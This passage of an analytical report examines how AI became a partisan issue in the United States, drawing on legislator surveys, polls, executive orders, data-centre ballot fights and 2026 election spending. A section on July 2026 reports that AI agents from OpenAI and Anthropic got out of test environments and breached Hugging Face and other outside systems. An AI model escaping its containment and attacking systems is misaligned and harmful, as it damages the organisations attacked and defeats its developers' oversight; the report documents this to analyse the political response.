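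Bail insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail, supported the bill. The director of their trade association helped to draft it and testified for it. This meant that an established industry was asking Republicans who might have defended a software company's secrets not to do so. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The testimony interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, and it helped turn a dispute about criminal justice into one about how the state used technology.

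Colorado's 2021 insurance law, which required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results, passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major exemptions, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Legislators argued about how much racial discrimination there was in insurance and whether AI contributed to it.

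A year later, some of the Republicans who had opposed that law voted to restrict facial recognition. The new law paused purchases of the technology by police and public schools, which was arguably a stronger measure than a reporting duty. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, from a trade association and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Jacobson and colleagues think it helped to have the academics' support and to cover schools and police together.

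This comparison is more useful than the one between Idaho and Colorado because the two votes took place in the same state, a year apart. But the insurance law regulated private companies, while the facial recognition law regulated public bodies. Republicans may have objected less to regulating public bodies, regardless of who testified.

Illinois shows how agreement between the parties can weaken as rules become more demanding. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to inform applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. In 2021 the legislature also required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A Republican spoke in favour of the change as a modest first step, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some early agreement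 was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak rule as a start and Republicans accepted it to avoid a stronger one.

### What the legislators said

The survey found the same pattern. Almost all the legislators (96%) wanted AI to be managed carefully, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. The parties also disagreed more about some uses of AI than others. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, the figures were 53% and 48%.

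The survey is too small to establish that the parties agreed on any particular issue. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators, and about 2% responded. Those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. About 43 were Democrats, so even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for Democrats. The large difference between the parties on formal regulation is probably real, but the survey could easily have missed moderate differences on questions where it found none.

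The case studies by Jacobson and colleagues also cover only laws that passed, so they leave out any bill that a party fight killed. This probably makes early policymaking look more harmonious than it was.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reported surveys in which Democratic officials supported AI regulation more than Republican officials did. Support rose between 2022 and 2023, and the gap between the parties did not change significantly. This limited evidence suggests that support initially grew among local officials in both parties.

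### Concern about AI changed sides

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its figures for each party include people who lean towards that party.

| More concerned than excited | Democrats | Republicans | All adults | Gap (D − R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | 37% | −14 |
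| 2022 | 31% | 45% | 38% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | 52% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | 51% | −9 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | 50% | +1 |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 52% | +7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, concern about AI rose by similar amounts in both parties, 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans. The gap between the parties therefore changed by 20 points, although the national figure was 52% in both years.

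Republicans became less worried about AI but hardly more excited. The share who were more excited than concerned was 9% in 2023 and 10% in 2026. Almost all of the shift was to the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which rose from 31% to 40%.

On the loyalty test, party was if anything a weaker guide to who was worried in 2026 than in 2023, since the gap had narrowed from 13 points to 7. But concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties did not change significantly. This fits elite-cue theory, since strong liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics closely. Some of the shift may also come from people switching parties without changing their views on AI.

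The partisan gap on jobs also reversed, almost entirely because more Democrats came to expect losses. In 2024, 58% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years. By 2026, the figures were 75% and 68%. The average change across the two parties was +7.5 points, while the gap between them shifted by 19 points, from 12 points higher among Republicans to 7 points higher among Democrats.

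All this happened before July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack therefore can't explain why concern shifted from one party to the other, and the existing trend could partly explain a wider gap after July.

### Most people still wanted regulation

Polls from the same months seem to show that AI was hardly a party issue. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters that month, 80% said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, about two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that 77% of Democrats and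 53% of Republicans held this view, although it describes the two parties as sharing it in "roughly equal measure".

| Opinion in early 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (D − R) | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | +6 | Fox News |
| AI development is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | +9 | YouGov |
| Worried about losing a job or hours to AI (employed people) | 50% | 32% | +18 | ScienceBlog |
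| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI | About 60% | About 40% | About +20 | Fox News |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | +24 | ScienceBlog |

The last row shows that the parties can differ on a view even when majorities in both hold it. They are closest on aims that few people would reject and furthest apart on questions that involve the government's record or other countries. AI safety was still largely a valence issue, while AI policy was becoming a position issue. The state legislators had divided similarly four years earlier.

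Some specific remedies were popular in both parties. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 people and found that about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. Their results call for some caution because their organisation, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against federal preemption of state AI laws. But they also ran an experiment in which each respondent considered a hypothetical congressional candidate with a randomly chosen party and position, and supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who supported preemption, while Republicans in Michigan and Louisiana disliked them.

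Few people were likely to base their vote on AI. In a poll by The Argument, a magazine, only 6% of voters named it as one of their two most important issues. Politicians therefore risked few votes by taking positions on AI that most of their own voters opposed.

### Signals from party leaders

In October 2023, President Joe Biden, a Democrat, ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

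The phrase "woke AI" tied AI to an existing dispute about race and diversity. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms, because Google had tried to make its images more diverse without allowing for historical subjects. Google apologised and suspended the feature. Many conservatives concluded that technology companies were building their politics into their products. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral.

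The largest legislative fight was over federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most such laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him, then withdrew her support and proposed removing the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote was more lopsided than the actual opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

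Republican leaders tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. According to Toscano and Stone, he also told his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. The order criticised Colorado for a 2024 law against discrimination by algorithms. Much the same issue had split the state's legislature over insurance in 2021.

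Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had worked at Google, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children. In February 2026 the White House sent the state's Senate leadership a letter calling the bill "unfixable". Utah is one of the most Republican states in the country, so the administration's opposition to AI regulation was not limited to Democratic proposals.

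The timing of these signals fits the polls reasonably well. The gap in concern between the parties changed by 4 points between 2023 and 2024, by 10 between 2024 and 2025, when the presidency changed hands, and by 6 the following year. Republicans and Democrats had also switched positions on telephone surveillance under a new president. But the parties had started to converge on AI before Trump returned, and a yearly survey can't separate the effect of his orders from that of other events.

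The division may also reflect different economic interests, since Democrats more often work in offices, where AI can already do some of the tasks. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference became statistically insignificant after accounting for education, and it reversed when the comparison was also limited to people in the same occupations and industries. Views on the risk of losing a job to AI did not differ significantly by party through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points appeared in early 2026, and occupation and education did not explain it in the same way. This suggests that interests explain the party difference in AI use better than the new difference in fear of AI.

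### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department, which used its model Claude on classified networks. Anthropic did not allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded that the company permit all lawful uses. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

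That day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and called it a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic went to court, and a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

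The quarrel was about who controls a military technology, like the 1946 argument between scientists and the army. This time the president cast it as a partisan dispute. Surveillance and autonomous weapons have no obvious connection to the dispute over diversity that produced the phrase "woke AI", but the phrase was already in use, and Republicans could tell from it which side to take.

It is less clear that they took it. The Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of well-known companies, came out a few months later. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which ranked 15th overall to OpenAI's 68th, had a party gap of only 1 point.

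The dispute may have improved Anthropic's reputation among Democrats enough to offset their growing dislike of AI companies, without much damaging it among Republicans. Or many people may have been judging a useful product and had not followed the news from the Pentagon. One year's score isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but it does show that supporters of each party still distinguished between AI companies.

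### Disagreement inside each party

Republican leaders contradicted one another on AI. Trump's adviser David Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen wanted fewer rules and faster construction of data centres. Senator Josh Hawley, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon warned about workers, children and the power of technology companies. Seventeen Republican governors had signed a letter against the ten-year ban on state AI laws. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy, who writes from the left, says the most convincing argument she has heard for regulating AI came from Bannon.

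Toscano and Stone tested some of these messages without telling respondents who had written them. Among all voters, 44% agreed with a statement by Hawley that AI works against "the working man", while 35% agreed with one by Sacks that the government should clear away red tape to help American companies win. These figures measure support for the arguments alone, so they can't show whether Republicans would still prefer Hawley's view after hearing that Trump's adviser opposed it.

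Democrats were also divided among themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill by a fellow Democrat in 2024, then signed a milder one in 2025. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination with reservations, and later supported a federal pause on state AI laws. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, called for a halt to building data centres, which many Democratic governors were trying to attract.

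These divisions may explain why the partisan gap in concern was still only 7 points in June 2026, whereas partisan gaps in behaviour over Covid-19 had reached 19 points within weeks. Republicans who distrusted AI could find senators and governors in their own party who agreed with them, and so could Democrats who liked it.

### Beliefs about who wins and loses

Politicians who want to use AI as an issue need voters who already have some idea of whom it helps and harms. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about generative AI, then answered eight questions about how a company's adoption of it would affect the company's profits, demand for its products, their price and quality, workers' skills, wages, hiring, and inequality between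 workers in the same occupation.

The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people who give similar combinations of answers. They chose a model with four groups:

- "Substituters" (37.5%) thought AI would replace workers' skills, lower wages and hiring, and give consumers worse products at higher prices. Only companies would benefit.
- "Complementers" (33.5%) thought AI would make workers more skilled and products better, though they also tended to expect higher prices and less hiring.
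- "Uncertains" (17%) mostly answered that they did not know.
- "Skeptics" (12%) expected AI to make little difference.

Substituters were more likely than Complementers to want AI taxes, AI regulation and less immigration, while Complementers were more likely to want education and retraining. Northeastern University reports that support for retraining crossed party lines.

Borwein and colleagues conclude that public attitudes are ready for politicians to exploit. In their American sample, Substituters were significantly more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues also found, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, that Democrats were especially inclined to prefer AI to moving work abroad. These results suggest that Republican politicians had more to gain from attacking AI and Democrats from defending it. Yet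 by June 2026, when the study of causal beliefs appeared, Democrats had become the more worried party and a Republican president was AI's most powerful supporter.

These results need not conflict, since they come from different years and different questions. But people's beliefs about the economics of AI evidently did not determine which party would become critical of it. In Canada, Substituters leaned towards the left-wing New Democrats even in 2023, so the same belief could accompany support for either the left or the right. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a planned series of four surveys over 18 months, which should show whether the belief groups have changed political sides.

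### An experiment on politicising AI

A study from late 2024, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), found that political messages about AI can make people less willing to act. The study surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and randomly assigned them to read one of three statements by an invented politician or no statement. The optimistic statement promised growth and new jobs, the pessimistic one promised to protect workers from job losses, and the balanced one did both. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

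Of those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted intervention | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

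The statements tended to weaken people's existing views. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic statement raised worry about jobs mostly among optimists. These effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country. In the 2006 nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, balanced information had widened disagreement between people with different values.

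Battiston and colleagues argue that parties have little reason to campaign on AI if doing so discourages people from acting. Their evidence is weaker than the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, suggests. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, and a politician attacking AI would use a statement closer to the pessimistic one. The effects are small, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Only about 3% of participants signed a petition, and the researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read.

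Participants also had to correctly answer questions about a statement before continuing, which might have annoyed some of them. The pessimistic group faced the same kind of questions without becoming significantly less willing to sign, but its message may have offset any annoyance.

The larger difference from real politics is that the invented politician had no party. The experiment tested arguments about AI, while Americans in 2025 and 2026 heard about AI from Trump and his opponents. It also tested a single message, whereas party leaders can repeat a message for years. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

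## What the AI incidents of 2026 changed in public opinion, elections and government

Before July 2026, most warnings about AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) described things that might happen. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack after getting out of a test environment. At the end of the month Anthropic reported that its models had also left test environments and gained access to outside systems on three occasions. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that by October agents from large technology firms had breached the websites of companies, research institutions and several government agencies.

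### Doubters, experts and an argument about open models

Experts first wanted to know what had happened. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, both wanted a much fuller account (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI promised a technical report but set no date for it.

Other people thought there was little to explain. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes replies that Casey Newton, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, received on the social network Bluesky. Some users called the attack a marketing stunt. Others said that software has no intentions, or that the models were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. Newton answered that OpenAI had failed for days to notice its own models attacking another company, which makes the company look bad, and that a firm losing its data has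 little reason to care whether the program was imitating a story. These are good answers, but replies from a few users of one social network don't show how many Americans dismissed the attack.

The industry's reaction had more political weight. Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese open models because the Trump administration had made American developers limit the cybersecurity abilities of their best models before releasing them. Within a week of OpenAI's statement, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. An Nvidia-led coalition also defended open models in a letter, just as Scott Bessent, a member of Trump's cabinet, was considering sanctions on Chinese developers accused of training their models on American ones. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

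The technology industry was soon using the attack in much the same dispute over open models and China that had absorbed DeepSeek's release 18 months earlier, even though OpenAI's models were closed and no Chinese company had taken part.

### Bills, a cancelled release and a voluntary accord

At the end of July dozens of organisations and academics asked Congress to investigate. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* describes most of them as progressive or public interest groups and says a Republican Congress was unlikely to take their advice. The list was not entirely left-wing, since the chief executive of one signatory, the Alliance for Secure AI, once managed a Republican senator's campaign.

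Members of Congress had already responded with bills. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. The same day, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

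Others used the attack to support proposals they had already made. Before OpenAI's statement, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had suggested that the National Security Agency should test the most powerful models before release. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted more money for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and his co-author on an AI safety bill, called for hearings and a vote on the bill. Congress went into recess for the election without passing any of these measures.

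The companies could act without Congress. OpenAI says in its safety framework that it will halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has suitable safeguards. Platformer thought the July attack met that definition, but OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. In September the company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and postponed its stock-market listing. By then, several heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace so that regulation could catch up.

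Trump rejected calls for more regulation because he thought it would help China. But in a June executive order, his administration had asked developers to voluntarily let the government review their most advanced models before release. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him that provides for internal and external auditors. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary but leaves room for later regulation. Trump called this approach "self-policing".

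The United States was about to hold an election, while the European Union had less to argue about because its AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, the EU also made its law without the competing campaign spending seen in the United States. In China, ynet reports, the government supervises algorithms centrally and builds data centres regardless of residents' objections.

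### What changed in the polls

The Associated Press (AP) and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed Americans on 24–28 September. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to AP's report in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pointer reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

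Those numbers look like a strong reaction to the summer's events until one compares them with polls from before July.

| Poll, 2026 | AI is moving too fast: all adults | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (D − R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 63% | 68% | 56% | +12 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 76% | 54% | +22 |

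Only the second and third rows offer a fair comparison. One YouGov poll, taken seven weeks before OpenAI's statement, asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace (YouGov, 2026). Another, which began four days after the statement, reported answers in the same terms (YouGov, 2026). Concern did not rise nationally, although it rose from 59% to 65% among independents. It fell slightly among Democrats and by 10 points among Republicans, so the common shift for the two parties was −6.5 points and the gap between them widened by 7 points.

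The wider gap could be due to chance. With about 500 supporters of each party in each poll, the margin of error for a change in the gap would be about 8 points even with ideal random sampling, and YouGov's volunteers are not a random sample. The fall among Republicans is more likely to be real, but two polls can't show whether the attack contributed to it. Concern among Republicans had been falling in Pew's yearly series since 2023.

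AP-NORC's gap of 22 points is much larger, partly, perhaps, because of how the question was asked. About one person in nine gave none of the three answers in YouGov's two later polls, while almost everybody chose one in YouGov's early-May poll and in AP-NORC's. Between those last two polls, the Democratic figure hardly changed (77% to 76%), while the Republican figure fell from 68% to 54%. The pollsters and wording differ, so this drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, but it points in the same direction.

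On the loyalty test, party probably predicted concern somewhat better after July than before. The parties divided because Republicans became less worried, not because the breaches frightened Democrats. That would make sense if Republicans were following Trump, who was telling them that slowing down meant losing to China.

The lack of any national rise is perhaps more surprising. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found in February that 63% held this view and another 16% were unsure. Most people who were likely to worry may have been worried already. The breaches were real, but they harmed only computer systems. If the deaths linked to chatbots in 2025 drew more public interest, the kind of harm may matter more than whether something has actually happened. However, a question about AI's speed is a crude measure of fear, since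 people can become more frightened of AI without changing their answer.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) repeats its winter question on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. This second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's statement. A third round may give a better measure of any change in opinion, because it could be compared with two rounds from before the statement.

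Democrats and Republicans still agreed on some aims in September. About eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers. Most supporters of both parties held these views. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

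Neither party had persuaded voters that it would handle AI better. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, though 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In April, Fox News (2026) had found that voters preferred the Democrats by 51% to 46%, apparently in a question that required them to choose one party. Either party had a nearly ideal opportunity to gain an advantage on a valence issue.

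### Data centres as the local form of the argument

Democrats campaigned mostly on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Ohio residents may get a vote on whether a developer can build one next to a school, but they have no vote on how OpenAI tests its agents. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), the consultant Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser to a Republican regulator, calls the buildings "the physical manifestation of the technology". He says most Americans dislike data centres even though they don't live near one.

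Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres reflected people's views of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. But CBS had found earlier in the year that people also worried about the environment and resources, and higher electricity bills are a reason to oppose a data centre whatever it is used for.

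The dispute over data centres was well under way before the July attack. At the end of May, a YouGov poll found that 60% of people opposed a data centre in their community and 24% favoured one. Opposition was 64% among Democrats and 52% among Republicans. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that opposition had reached 76% in NBC News's election-day exit poll. Much of this apparent increase may come from differences between the polls. Among people who gave YouGov an opinion, 71% were opposed, and the exit poll covered only voters, while YouGov surveyed all adults.

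Democratic politicians had begun campaigning on data centres about a year before the election. According to ynet, citing a Politico investigation, no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign. Ynet also credits the Hugging Face attack with helping to turn the election, but it dates the attack to September instead of July, and most of the data-centre campaign came before both dates.

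Voters decided on data centres directly in dozens of places. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* compares two counts:

- Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects.
- Stateline, using a different tracker, reported on election night that 33 restrictions had passed or were leading, with about a dozen still uncounted.

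The second count was incomplete and probably included a few measures that the first left out, so the two counts don't really conflict. The record of about 40 victories and one defeat is remarkable, but it exaggerates how many places want a ban. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules. Others were advisory. Opponents also tend to organise votes where they have a good chance of winning.

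The elections for higher office are harder to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown also defeated Senator Jon Husted after attacking his support for tax breaks for the industry. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

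Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make Texas the "epicenter of AI development", but in August 2026 he froze new grid connections for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and beat him. Husted also lost, though he had kept his position. Voters may have distrusted Abbott's late change, or they may have voted mainly on other issues.

Democrats won almost everywhere in 2026, taking at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, takes their surprise win in New Jersey's second district as a sign that data centres mattered. Showing this would require evidence that Democrats gained more in districts with a data-centre dispute than in otherwise similar districts without one.

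### What 56% of voters said

In NBC's exit poll, 23% called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor. The combined 56% is the most quoted figure of the election. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) goes further than these answers in its headline, and its summary says that a majority called data centres a "top issue".

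Voters can name more than one major factor. Someone angry about prices, corruption, immigration and data centres may name all four, and the answer doesn't show which would have been enough to change their vote. The question also combined two subjects, so the responses can't distinguish people who fear that AI will escape human control from people who fear a higher electricity bill.

The Cato Institute has collected polls that made people compare issues, and these gave very different results. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% of respondents named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that they ranked tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. In several of NBC's own exit polls, the subject came last, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption.

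These findings are compatible, because most voters took AI and data centres into account but almost none ranked them first. CBS also found they were a major factor for over half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, since the American television networks have shared exit-poll interviews in past elections.

State figures are another reason for caution. In Ohio, which had 21 ballot measures and a Senate race full of arguments about data centres, 55% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, compared with 53% in Mississippi. If local campaigns had made the subject much more important, the gap would probably be larger, although Mississippi may have had local disputes of its own.

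Voters who gave the subject this much weight were more likely to support Democrats. Some may have chosen a Democrat because of data centres, but others were probably already Democrats and had heard their candidates talk about them all year, as Lenz's work on voters adopting their leaders' views would suggest. CBS found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but voted Republican anyway, so party loyalty outweighed the issue, at least for them.

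The campaign may still have changed which party people trust. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a Hart Research poll in which Democrats led by 21 points on AI data centres among voters in contested areas. Climate Power, which published the poll, had promoted the issue. Even so, the lead is much larger than in AP-NORC's September survey, which found the parties nearly tied on AI, perhaps because Democrats had a clear position on data centres but several competing ones on AI itself.

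### The money on each side

Two networks of campaign groups fought over AI regulation, both financed largely by AI investors and companies. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants one national set of rules instead of separate state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First supports stricter rules and opposes letting federal law override state laws. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

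Their best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, lost by about four points to a candidate backed by the governor and by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Published totals for this race and the whole campaign differ. The first column below uses The Intercept's analysis of official filings and related totals, which HR NEWS (2026) reports, and the second uses ynet's figures.

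| Spending, $ million | Two main networks, to late October | All groups on each side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting Bores | 13.2 | 19 |
| Opposing Bores | 8.2 | 8 |
| All races, both sides | 59.2 | 72.3 |

The $59.2 million total combines $50.7 million in primaries with general-election spending of $7.4 million from Leading the Future and $1.1 million from Public First. The $72.3 million total consists of $44.4 million from supporters of regulation and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Almost $6 million of the roughly $13 million difference is extra support for Bores, presumably from groups outside the Public First network. Other such groups and spending in the last week could account for the rest.

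The press also reports much larger sums, but they measure other things. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and it still had $34 million unspent in the autumn. According to ynet, Democrats and others spent over $103 million on advertisements that attacked big technology companies or mentioned data centres.

Supporters of regulation therefore spent more than their opponents, even though the industry's funds had frightened many politicians a year earlier. It is unclear what either side's spending achieved. Bores had the most AI-related money behind him and lost, and the publicity may have helped him as much as the attacks hurt. The two networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes the retreat to the industry discovering how unpopular data centres were.

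### Congress in December 2026

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, while Trump remains president. In late 2026 they agreed that AI needed binding rules, but not on what the rules should be or who in Congress should write them.

Their most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its main provisions. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report incidents, assess safety continually and submit to independent audits. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model, even inside the company, after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

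Obernolte and Trahan presented the bill as a single national standard, but they may now split over how far it should override state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. She also wants companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

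Blair Levin, a former Democratic official, had predicted in October that a Democratic House would refuse any bill that broadly overrides state law and that Trump would refuse one that leaves state laws alone. Swarztrauber thought a deal might still be possible if preemption covered only safety testing. Meanwhile, the states can keep passing their own laws without Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

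Congress also has an older problem, since many committees can claim authority over AI. In 1945 senators used a new committee to take control of atomic energy from colleagues who dealt with the armed forces. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, would not rule out a special panel on AI. Some of the Democrats who expect to lead existing committees have lobbied against it to protect their own authority, even though their party wants to regulate AI. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee of both houses, ran for Democratic leader but lost to the incumbent, Chuck Schumer. Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

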